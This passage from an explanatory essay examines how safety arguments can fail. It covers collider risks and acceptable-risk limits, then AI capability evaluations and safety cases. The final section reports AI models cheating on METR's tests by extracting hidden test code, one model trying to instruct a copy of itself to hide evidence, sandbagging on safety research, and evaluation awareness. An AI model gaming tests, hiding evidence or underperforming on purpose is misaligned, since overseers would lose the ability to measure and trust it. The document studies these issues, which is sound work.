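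Johnson recounts in detail how the argument for collider safety changed. In 1999 physicists assured the public that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might make one if space has extra dimensions. A CERN group argued in 2003 that any such black holes would evaporate by Hawking radiation. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned that theory, and CERN commissioned the work that led to Giddings and Mangano's paper.

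In under a decade, one argument failed and another lost some of its support, but the conclusion stayed the same. Johnson thinks this may show that the physicists were looking for reasons to support a conclusion they had already reached. The episode also shows that an argument can fail without making the disaster likely, because other reasons to think the machine was safe remained.

### Strangelets and the limit of 1,000 deaths

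Dar and colleagues' bound on the risk from strangelets, one in 50 million over ten years, is equivalent to 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the reasoning behind it. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁰ ≈ 0.3%

They say that this "would easily overshadow the risk estimate". The comparison needs care, because 0.3% is the chance of a mistake, while the risk estimate is an upper bound on the chance of a disaster. The possibility of a mistake would add less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ to the risk only if the chance of disaster, given a mistake, were below one in 1.5 million. That condition is hard to meet, so the objection still holds.

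For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable limit. They took the loss as 6.5 billion lives, the world's population at the time, and left out future generations. If people would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster must be at most 1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The risk from argument failure alone must fit within that limit:

P(X|not A) × P(not A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

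The table shows how low the second unknown would have to be for different values of the first.

| Chance that the safety argument fails | Highest acceptable chance of disaster if it fails |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 65,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 6,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 650 (0.15%) |

Ord and colleagues chose the bottom row for the sake of argument, though they thought one in 10,000 was generous to the LHC. Even then, they thought it overly bold to put the chance of disaster below 0.15% without a substantive reason. They concluded that CERN's safety report should not be the last word and that a group with expertise beyond physics should examine the missing terms, but they did not conclude that the LHC was dangerous.

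The limit of 1,000 deaths was only an illustration, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. According to a correction to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, an article on a 2008 conference in Oxford, Ord put the chance of disaster at between one in 10,000 and one in a million. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, that means 6,500 to 650,000 expected deaths.

### The chance of disaster if the argument fails

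The weakest point in the method is P(X|not A), the probability of a catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what value to give it.

One approach is to assume that disaster is certain if the safety argument is unsound. This gives a valid upper bound on the risk, but one far too high to be useful. If the argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the bound for the LHC would be 650,000 expected deaths. The bound would be the same for any other project with the same stakes and an equally good safety report.

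The alternative is to ask how likely the disaster would seem if nobody had made the argument. A strangelet disaster would still require all five of Kent's conditions to hold, and physicists had reasons to doubt several of them without relying on Dar and colleagues' 30 steps. But a deep enough error in physical theory could undermine both those reasons and the argument. The estimate was easier for the Shuttle, because engineers could look at how often other rockets had failed.

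The chance that the argument is wrong and the chance of disaster if it is wrong must also refer to the same kind of error. Suppose one safety report in 100 contains an error, but only one error in 100 affects the conclusion. An analyst can count every error, using one in 100 as the chance of failure and a very low chance of disaster given failure, because most errors are harmless. Or she can count only the serious errors, using one in 10,000 and a higher chance of disaster. If she combines the first failure rate with the second chance of disaster, she overstates the risk a hundredfold. This is easy to do with the evidence from retractions and drug doses, which mixes serious errors with trivial ones.

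### Whether the formula forbids everything

At the Oxford conference, Mangano, who had co-written the black hole analysis, objected that he could apply a one-in-1,000 chance of error "to everything". Ord replied that the reasoning should apply only to experiments that threaten humanity's existence, because people can recover from other mistakes. Asked whether he could name another such experiment, Ord said no.

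A related objection is that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel. This answer works for pencils, but it makes the method depend on someone's judgement of which dangers are plausible, which is what people disagreed about for colliders.

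Johnson makes the same distinction in reply to a joke by the physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed, who said there was a tiny quantum-mechanical chance of the LHC producing dragons that might eat us. Johnson writes that the critics were worried about a specific mechanism that physicists themselves had published, and that the tiny chance quantum mechanics gives to almost any event would be equally irrelevant in a debate about cigarettes. *Small Theories and Large Risks* (Ćirković, 2012) considers a harder case, in which an improbable theory predicts a catastrophe with high probability. Plaga's theory of radiating black holes is close to such a case. If every such theory counted, anyone could raise the estimated risk of a project by inventing one.

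The formula also counts only the risk of going ahead, not the benefits. Mangano told the conference that jeopardising the future of scientific research would itself be a global catastrophe. That claim about the value of research is relevant to how much risk is acceptable, but it does not make a safety argument more reliable.

The formula also applies to the paper that introduced it. Ord and colleagues suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take reported probabilities at face value. In the original example, the estimate becomes

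(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷

This is ten times lower than their own answer but still a hundred times higher than the report's.

"Probing the Improbable" cites, as one of its examples, a flaw in RHIC's safety case that Tegmark and Bostrom's bound corrected five years after the collider started. It warns that this correction might also be flawed, but does not mention Kent's 2005 objection to it.

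### Independent arguments and shared assumptions

Any safety argument could be wrong, but adding a second can reduce the chance of having no sound argument. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and their failures are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million.

Now suppose both arguments rely on the same measurement, which has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong. The chance that both fail is then at least one in 10,000, a hundred times higher, and more arguments based on that measurement cannot reduce it below that.

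Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, calculated how much doubt about an assumption lowers confidence in safety-critical software, such as the program that shuts down a nuclear reactor. In their example, tests give 90% confidence that the software is reliable enough, as long as the test conditions match real use. There is a 10% chance that the conditions don't match, and the worst-case assumption is that the software then isn't reliable enough. Confidence falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. A second argument of the same strength, based on a different assumption, helps only if the two assumptions are unlikely to be false together.

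| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence in the software |
|---|---|
| 1% (the same as if they were independent) | 89.1% |
| 5% (partly linked) | 85.5% |
| 10% (always false together) | 81%, no better than one argument |

Bloomfield and Littlewood doubted that real arguments are ever fully independent. An engineer who learns that her tests did not match real use should doubt her other assumptions too, because she understands the system less well than she thought.

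An experiment on computer programs supports their doubt. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write 27 versions of an anti-missile program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. They ran each version on a million test cases, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But several programs failed on the same test far more often than expected if failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed together. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

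Partial independence can still be useful. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), on the same question for programs written by AI, cites a later finding that several versions can be more reliable than one even when their failures are linked. Occasionally, the failure of one argument strengthens another, as with the arguments about the decay and electric charge of black holes in Giddings and Mangano's layered case. Ord and colleagues praised that case as a good example of how to reduce the chance of argument failure.

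### Replication and opposed teams

Ord and colleagues recommended three checks. If an argument implies how often smaller accidents will happen, people can compare that rate with the record. Other researchers can repeat the calculations independently, preferably with different models. And a "blue" team of experts can try to assess the risk objectively while a "red" team of devil's advocates tries to show that there is a danger, after which the teams criticise each other's work over several rounds. Ord and colleagues thought such methods could often cut the chance of error by several powers of ten, but they gave no evidence for a figure that large.

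Kent unofficially played the red team's part for RHIC, and Busza and colleagues revised their review in response. Ordinary review is less reliable. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnets failed violently in a test because its designers and four engineering reviews had missed what the director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built it, called a "very simple balance of forces". Bloomfield and Littlewood mention a study of more than a century of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, which found that physicists were consistently too confident in the accuracy of their figures, even though they had checked one another's work throughout.

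A red team also needs people who know the subject but have no stake in the answer, and Johnson argues that particle physics had very few. About half the world's particle physicists used CERN, and most of the others knew physicists who did. He quotes John Ellis, who co-wrote the LHC safety review, telling *Physics World* in 2010 that such reviews were "a foregone conclusion". Ellis meant that the cosmic-ray argument had already settled the question, but someone who believes that is unlikely to search hard for a flaw.

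### Use in courts and in AI safety cases

Johnson wanted to help judges decide lawsuits against risky experiments. He accepted that a very low calculated probability is of little use when the chance of an error is much greater. He proposed that courts look at what makes a mistake more or less likely, rather than estimate the missing terms. They would consider whether the experts' careers depend on the result, how the organisation treats dissent, and how many judgement calls the argument requires. In *Uncertain Risks* (2021) he calls this a qualitative meta-analysis. It avoids invented numbers, but it can show only that an argument deserves suspicion, because an expert with a stake in the outcome may still be right.

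Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, kept the numbers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use. They examined a small part of one for an AI system, which argues that the system could not give dangerous help to computer hackers. The part they chose claims that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days, and it depends on seven components, all of which have to hold. If the components are independent and equally strong, 95% confidence in the claim requires a confidence p in each, where

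p⁷ = 0.95

so p is about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues thought it would be extremely difficult to justify that much confidence in any of the seven. The complete case would be harder still, since it has many more components, and 95% might not be enough for the most serious harms. They recommended that developers bring in outsiders whose job is to find flaws, and suggested that several different arguments for the same claim might make the target easier to reach.

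## How small a probability is small enough, and who decides

Even when a safety argument is sound, someone must still decide whether the remaining risk is small enough. The number people quote most often for this is the "three in a million" credited to Arthur Compton, the physicist Oppenheimer consulted in 1942 about the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

### Compton's three in a million

The threshold of three in one million comes from an article Pearl Buck wrote for *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, in March 1959. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. According to Buck, Compton said he would not proceed if calculation showed that the chance of the bomb vaporising the Earth was "more than approximately three in one million". She added that the calculated figure was "slightly less", so the project continued.

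Compton's limit for acceptable risk was three in a million. Buck reported only that the calculated risk was just below this limit, and the 1946 ignition report gives no figure for that risk.

About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton might have defended that limit in a war that killed tens of millions. But Buck also quotes him as saying it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind, which, taken literally, would mean accepting no risk at all.

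Compton may not have named the figure. Bethe thought that Buck, a novelist with no scientific training, had completely misunderstood him. Nautilus points out that many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises the question of how much of the interview took place. Kent thinks Compton probably did name it, because he apparently never corrected an article that made him look willing to gamble with humanity's future.

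In November 1975, Horace Dudley repeated the number in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as the probability the physicists had found, although it had originally been a limit, not an estimate. Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory told the government the same in a classified letter. Dudley accepted some of the criticism but suggested that ordinary hydrogen in the oceans might still react. The magazine's editor answered that this would take temperatures and pressures like those inside the Sun, and closed the debate.

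When Kent asked about Compton's figure in 2000, Bethe called it "far, far too large" and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Bethe may have understated how much doubt there once was. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment published in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023), suspects that the exchange with Dudley had left Bethe sick of the subject.

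The number has also changed in retelling. In Horgan's own account, Compton approved the test after calculating odds "slightly less" than one in three million. That is about one-ninth of three in a million, and the account again presents the limit on acceptable risk as a calculated probability. The physicist Max Tegmark has since proposed a "Compton constant" for the risk from advanced AI.

### Expected deaths from a strangelet

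Forty years after Buck's article, physicists published upper bounds on the probability of the end of the world, but nobody had said how low those bounds had to be. Kent compared them by expected loss, multiplying each bound on the risk of RHIC creating a dangerous strangelet by the world's population, then six billion. The table applies his method to all the bounds.

| Evidence behind the bound | Upper bound for RHIC's ten years | Expected deaths if the risk equals the bound |
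|---|---|---|
| The Moon: iron on iron, at lower energy | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars: fast destruction | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Exploding stars: slow destruction | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| The Moon: very heavy nuclei on iron | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| The Moon: iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Only the lowest bound guarantees less than one expected death, and even that is like a one-in-eight chance of killing somebody.

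Alvaro de Rújula, one of the three physicists who derived the bounds from exploding stars, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply a bound by the world's population. Most people ignore a one in 50 million risk of death, which Kent compares to an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. But a risk that is trivial for each person can still be large for a population when six billion people bear it at once.

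Sharks kill a few people each year, whereas a collider would kill either nobody or everybody. Kent argued that this makes the collider worse for two reasons. First, people generally dislike gambles with large losses, which is why they buy insurance even though insurers expect to profit from it. Second, the loss of N lives is at least N times as bad as the loss of one. If both principles hold, a one in 50 million chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as certainly killing 120.

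Kent then asked how many deaths would be acceptable if RHIC were certain to cause them. He guessed that most people would answer fewer than about ten, and was confident that no government would have authorised the machine if it were certain to kill 120 people. The answers already take the benefits of the research into account, because the people answering know what RHIC is for.

### The wording that the physicists withdrew

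The physicists had originally described these bounds as reassuring. Dar and colleagues called theirs "safe and stringent". In the first version of their review, Busza and colleagues wrote that Dar's result was 100 million times below the value required for RHIC to be safe. Dar's bound was one in 50 million, so the required value would be a probability of 2. Since no probability can exceed 1, by that standard a machine would count as safe even if it would probably destroy the Earth within five years.

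Busza and colleagues withdrew their reassurances after Kent's criticism, but this had little effect outside physics. Kent understood that the US government had approved RHIC partly on the basis of the first version of their paper, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again or tell the press. In April 2003, the laboratory's website still directed readers to that version.

Busza and colleagues also argued that the theoretical case against strangelets was convincing enough without any bound. On this view, the table above is irrelevant, since the true number of expected deaths may be zero. Kent agreed that the bounds were not estimates, and thought that relying on theory might be defensible. But he objected that the public had instead heard that the cosmic-ray evidence was enough.

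Relying on theory alone requires great trust in it. The physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, who supported RHIC, wrote that the word "unlikely" was not enough to calm fears of total disaster, however often anyone repeated it. Theory and bounds together would make a stronger case than either alone, though the bounds rest partly on the same theory.

### Limits taken from radiation policy

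Kent looked for an acceptable limit in existing government rules. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required that the risk of serious harm to health from a nuclear waste site stay below one in 100,000 per year, and that operators keep reducing it until it was below one in a million. The rule covered accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people.

If an accident would kill five people, a one in a million annual risk means five millionths of an expected death per year. The same expected loss from a disaster that kills six billion people requires an annual probability of

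(5 × 10⁻⁶) ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵

or one in a million billion. Dar and colleagues' main bound is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, about two million times higher.

The limit is lower still if future generations count. Kent assumed that ten billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, with each person living for a century. That makes 10¹⁷ future lives, ten million times the number alive at any one time, and lowers the limit to about 10⁻²² per year. He admitted that this calculation was crude and that people disagree about whether the absence of future generations is a loss to anyone.

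He also considered several objections:

- **Benefits.** A limit based only on deaths ignores the possibility that research will save lives. Kent accepted that this might justify a looser limit than 10⁻¹⁵, but then physicists would have to argue that the benefits outweigh the risk. They had argued that the risk was negligible.
- **Other values.** People take risks for pleasure, so perhaps humanity should too. Kent replied that saving lives is the aim people share most widely, and that nobody had proposed an alternative with comparable support.
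- **Natural risks.** An asteroid big enough to threaten human survival hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Officials at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below about one in a billion per year. Dar and colleagues' bound narrowly misses this limit. Kent thought the test irrational, because an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die naturally.

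The most serious objection to strict limits is that they might stop nearly all research. A limit of 10⁻¹⁵ is so low that the chance of an error in the safety argument would probably exceed it. Any experiment for which somebody had proposed a plausible disaster would therefore fail.

Kent said people should reconsider the policy if it proved impossible to apply, but that nobody had shown this. He thought more theoretical work and cautious early experiments could have greatly reduced the bounds for RHIC. He may be right, but he gave no reason to think the bounds could have reached 10⁻¹⁵. His calculation is more useful as evidence of inconsistency than as a workable rule, because it shows that scientists were willing to accept a far weaker guarantee for the whole planet than Britain required for a few people living near a waste site.

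### Judges with a stake in the result

Kent wanted someone other than the experimenters to choose the limit. At Los Alamos, the people building the bomb had assessed its danger in secret, and the government kept the 1946 report classified until 1973. The closest thing to an outside check came in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, when Teller asked Gregory Breit's group to redo the ignition calculation from first principles. According to Wellerstein, the group found better ways to approach the problem but reached essentially the same conclusion.

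The RHIC assessment was public, but the laboratories chose who would carry it out. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) traces the alarm to a letter published in *Scientific American* in July 1999, in which a reader, Walter Wagner, feared that RHIC might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but mentioned strangelets as "a speculative but quite respectable possibility". Brookhaven's director then appointed four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. Dar and his two co-authors worked at CERN, which was planning heavy-ion collisions of its own.

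Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist and former secretary general of the Pugwash disarmament conferences, criticised these reviews in 2000. He wrote that most of the colleagues he had discussed the matter with seemed more concerned with public relations than with scientific objectivity. He thanked several people for their help without naming them, so that nobody would associate them with his views.

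CERN's physicists drew a different lesson from the dispute over RHIC and avoided giving a probability. In 2008 John Ellis, who co-wrote the LHC safety review, gave a talk on the subject to colleagues, and an audience member remarked that he had "very wisely" not used the word "probability". Ellis agreed. The questioner reasoned that, with so much at stake, critics could use any number, however small, to argue against running the LHC. When the astronomer Martin Rees said that the risk was at most one in 50 million, Ellis obtained a statement in which Rees said he had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk.

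People often read an upper bound as an estimate, which is a legitimate reason to be careful with numbers. Johnson accepts this, but thinks it can still be sensible to treat a bound as the risk when an experiment's only benefit is knowledge. And without any numbers, nobody can compare the risk with a limit.

Even experts can misread the few numbers that appear. Mangano, who co-wrote the black hole analysis, spoke in Oxford of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Johnson's text presents this as the odds of a disaster, but his footnote explains that it was the chance of a particular white dwarf surviving if dangerous black holes were possible. If the analysis is sound, that is strong evidence against dangerous black holes, but it isn't the probability that the LHC will make one.

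### How the lawsuits ended

Opponents also asked judges to stop the colliders. Wagner sued to stop RHIC in 1999 and 2000, and the case ended with a dismissal in 2001. The suits against the LHC failed too:

- **Switzerland.** A court dismissed a case in 2008 because CERN's treaty with the country gives it immunity.
- **European Court of Human Rights.** In August 2008, the court refused to order a halt, in a short email that gave no reasons.
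- **Germany.** A plaintiff wanted the government to use its membership of CERN to prevent the machine from running at full power. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear the complaint in 2010, saying that a general distrust of physical laws was not enough.
- **United States.** Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the Department of Energy in Hawaii, where they argued that the government should have prepared an environmental impact statement before contributing to the LHC. In 2008, Judge Helen Gillmor ruled that the American share of the project was too small for the law to apply. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, partly because a speculative fear of harm did not entitle anyone to sue.

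None of the courts compared the evidence for and against a disaster in detail. Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", and he did not ridicule the plaintiffs. A win for the plaintiffs in Hawaii would not have settled the matter either, because the law could only have required a pause while officials wrote the statement.

### Why the usual legal tests break down

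American courts can stop an activity because it is too dangerous. In 1946, a railway company asked a federal appeals court to stop a coal company from removing the underground pillars that supported a mountainside above the railway's track. The judges accepted that a landslide was unlikely to hit a train, but they overturned a lower court's refusal to stop the mining because a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Read literally, this means the acceptable probability of death is zero, as Bridgman held in his letter about the underwater test. That standard would also forbid running the trains, since they always carry some risk of a fatal accident.

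Some courts grant a temporary halt if the plaintiff raises "serious questions" and has much more to lose than the defendant. When the plaintiff claims that an experiment could end the world, that harm outweighs any delay to the experiment, so the decision depends entirely on whether the questions are serious. A judge might have only ten days before the hearing to study physics that takes years to learn.

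Richard Posner, a federal judge and legal scholar, tried weighing costs against benefits in a 2004 book. He valued each life at $50,000, because people ask for very little money to accept a tiny risk, and doubled the total to allow for future generations. After discounting, human extinction came to about $500 trillion. He assumed a one in a million chance of disaster over RHIC's ten years, which gives an expected loss of

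$500 trillion ÷ 1,000,000 = $500 million

Posner put RHIC's benefits at $2.1 billion, only $400 million more than its costs apart from the risk of disaster. With that risk included, the costs exceeded the benefits by $100 million, and he concluded that RHIC was probably not worth running.

Johnson reversed Posner's result with two small changes. Posner had admitted that his figure for the benefits was arbitrary, so Johnson raised it to $3 billion and lowered the value of a life to $35,000, which gave RHIC a gain of $1.1 billion. But he also argued that a death is no less bad because it was unlikely, so Posner should have used the $5 million per life that economists infer from the wages of people in dangerous jobs. At Posner's odds, that makes the expected loss $30 billion, far more than any plausible benefit. Johnson concluded that the method was of little help in judging the case, since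 reasonable people could use it to support either side.

The rules American judges use to assess expert witnesses don't help much either. Judges consider whether anyone can test a theory and whether the scientific community accepts it. The only direct test of whether the LHC would destroy the Earth was to switch it on, and the community that accepted its safety also wanted to use it.

### Johnson's proposals for judges

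Johnson's alternative, a qualitative review of the experts and their argument, covers four sources of error:

1. **The theory may be wrong.** A judge should trust a theory less if it is new or if physicists are still arguing about it. The successive arguments about black holes count against CERN here.
2. **The work may contain mistakes.** Giddings and Mangano relied on eight white dwarfs, and for five of them they cited a single paper from 2007. The astronomers who wrote it could hardly have known that anyone would use it to judge the safety of the Earth.
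3. **Honest people may deceive themselves.** Someone who has spent a career on a machine will find it painful to believe that it is dangerous. The board that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam that struck the wing.
4. **Experts may have something to gain.** Their jobs, funding or standing may depend on the answer.

Courts are good at investigating the last two, because they can demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath. In 2017, Johnson added a test that compares what experts say about their own experiment with what they say about other risks. The physicist Lisa Randall called the danger from LHC black holes "essentially nonexistent", but she blamed the 2008 financial crisis on experts who ignored unlikely events, and warned that experts have conflicts of interest. She acknowledged the tension. The tension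 proves little by itself, because physicists could cite the survival of old white dwarfs as evidence and the bankers had nothing comparable.

An outsider can also find mistakes. Kent's original paper gave the weakest Moon-based bound as twice its true value, and Johnson repeated the error in 2009. Johnson's later questions about the figures led Kent to correct it in 2015.

Johnson thought his preliminary findings looked "unpromising for CERN", but took no position on whether a judge should stop the LHC. His tests could help a judge decide how much to trust the experts, but not how much doubt is too much. A judge who concluded that the safety case had a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong would still need an acceptable limit, and the law offers only the "whatever odds" of the railway case. Kent wanted people to agree on such limits before anyone proposed a dangerous experiment, as space scientists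 did for contaminating other planets, but colliders had no safety regulator to set them.

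## What testing can and cannot rule out for AI hazards

The leading AI developers have set limits in advance, much as Kent wanted for dangerous experiments, but they chose the limits themselves and defined them by ability rather than probability. A **capability threshold** is a level of ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. For example, one of OpenAI's thresholds is the point at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Developers test a model to judge how near it is to such a threshold.

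### The inability argument

While a model is below a threshold, its developer can make an **inability argument**, which holds that the model can't cause a certain harm because tests show it lacks an ability the harm requires. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers were relying mainly on this argument to claim that their systems couldn't cause a catastrophe. Geneticists reasoned similarly about weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory.

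*Safety Cases* (2024) describes how a developer can test whether an AI model is capable of causing a catastrophe. A red team, a group of testers who think like attackers, lists the ways in which users or the model itself could cause one if nothing restricted them. For each, the team designs a proxy task that anyone able to cause the catastrophe that way could also do. For instance, a model that can't break into a small shop's network presumably can't break into a bank's. The developer then trains the model further on examples of the proxy tasks, in case it has an ability it doesn't normally use. If the model still fails, the developer concludes that it couldn't cause the harm or enable a user to cause it, even with every restriction removed.

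The conclusion depends mainly on four premises:

1. The tests draw out everything the model can do.
2. The model behaves in a test as it would anywhere else.
3. The proxy tasks are so close to the real ones that a model which fails them would fail in reality.
4. The model's ability doesn't grow before the next test.

Testing also depends on a complete list of dangers, as the 1946 ignition report did. In late 2026, American security agencies issued a statement about recent advances in cryptography, and the government and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers could not break. The details were still unclear. Mowshowitz warned in *AI #197*, one of his weekly surveys of AI news, that AI would gain new capabilities "in ways you were not considering in advance".

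Developers expected that the argument would eventually stop applying to their models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that models will cross thresholds for dangerous abilities if they keep improving, and that developers will then have to show that nobody can use those abilities to cause unacceptable harm.

### Tests show the least a model can do

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes its evaluations as "a lower bound for potential capabilities" because better prompts, further training or longer runs might draw out more.

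An inability argument needs an upper bound on what the model can do. Passing a test shows that a model can do a task, but failing does not prove that it cannot, just as a pupil who leaves an exam question blank may know how to solve it but have run out of time.

One of the biology tests nearly gave false reassurance. Eight people from SecureBio, a group that tests models' knowledge of dangerous biology, gave the agent questions about human pathogens. Partway through, the agent stopped making long chains of searches and calculations and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. The cause was apparently a change to the product. Its scores on those questions fell below those of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Testers who hadn't noticed the change might have concluded that the newer model knew less.

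### No successes in thirty runs

OpenAI also tested whether the agent could attack a computer network. It built a copy of a small online shop's system and asked the agent to get from one computer to the sensitive data in the shop's cloud storage. It ran three versions of the test 30 times each. In the first, the agent had only the goal and a login key. In the second, it also had a rough plan, and in the third, it had part of the code needed for the attack. Neither the agent nor any of the other models succeeded without the code. With it, the agent and two older models succeeded most of the time.

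By the rule of three, 30 failures in 30 runs give an upper bound of 10% on the chance of success per attempt. At 10% per attempt, someone who tried 100 times would be almost certain to succeed at least once, since

1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.997%

The result therefore shows only that the agent was unreliable, not that it was unable to succeed. OpenAI would have needed 3,000 failed runs to lower the upper bound on the agent's chance of success to one in 1,000 per attempt.

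The bound also applies only to attempts of the same kind. The agent's success rate went from zero to high when OpenAI supplied some of the code, which a real attacker might already have. Failed runs without the code would not have revealed this, however many there were.

Readers could easily miss that a run of failures is only weak evidence that a model cannot do a task. OpenAI calculated confidence intervals for its tests by resampling, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the existing results and measuring how much the average varies. If all 30 results are failures, every new sample also consists of 30 failures, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. OpenAI warned that this method could produce intervals that were too narrow when a pass rate was close to 0% or 100%.

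OpenAI also recorded the models' partial progress. They found two of the shop's servers and occasionally a password, but rarely got further. Knowing which step a model fails at is better evidence than a count of final failures, as it was for the K-12 bacteria. OpenAI cautioned that this measure was rough because it left out some steps that were hard to detect.

### Three time horizons for one model

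METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability in software work by its time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds on 50% of attempts. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk step up from its predecessor.

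Seven months later, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model. The method no longer gave a usable answer, because the estimate depended on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In some tasks the model used code hidden in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests METR would use to mark it. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

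| How METR counted the runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The first and last figures differ by a factor of more than 20, and 11,400 hours is over five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because a run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating as success is the worst-case assumption, and it gives a figure far above the upper limit of what METR's tasks can measure, which METR put at about 16 hours in May 2026. The tasks can show that a model's ability reaches at least that limit, but they can't show how far beyond it the ability might extend.

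METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below Critical, OpenAI's highest threshold for AI that improves itself. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement may well have been right, but METR made it because the model was unlikely to be far ahead of the trend, without having seen the model fail at the relevant tasks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists the possibility that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of the company's own assessment.

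METR also disclosed that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information. METR reported that OpenAI's review had not changed any of its conclusions, but asked readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Models that recognise a test

The second premise fails if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they look for it in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found it in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, when the model was set to reason at length, according to the news site Forkast. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an account of OpenAI's system card for a later version, reported that the new model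 showed more evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

These figures include only awareness that appears in the text. A model might also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, so 41.1% is a lower bound.

A model that knows it is being tested still has to solve the problems, so awareness doesn't by itself make a result wrong. On a test of ability, awareness matters if the model holds back. In November 2026, *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If a model can score below its ability on one kind of task, testers have less reason to trust a low score on another. Awareness matters more on tests of whether a model would break a rule, because the model may follow the rule only when it recognises a test.

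GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour included attempts to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse ones too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection rather than become safer.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

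The gap between proxy tasks and real ones is especially wide in biology. Models can beat experts on written questions about laboratory methods, but making a virus also takes physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps people do hands-on laboratory work.

Researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. The models were the strongest available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

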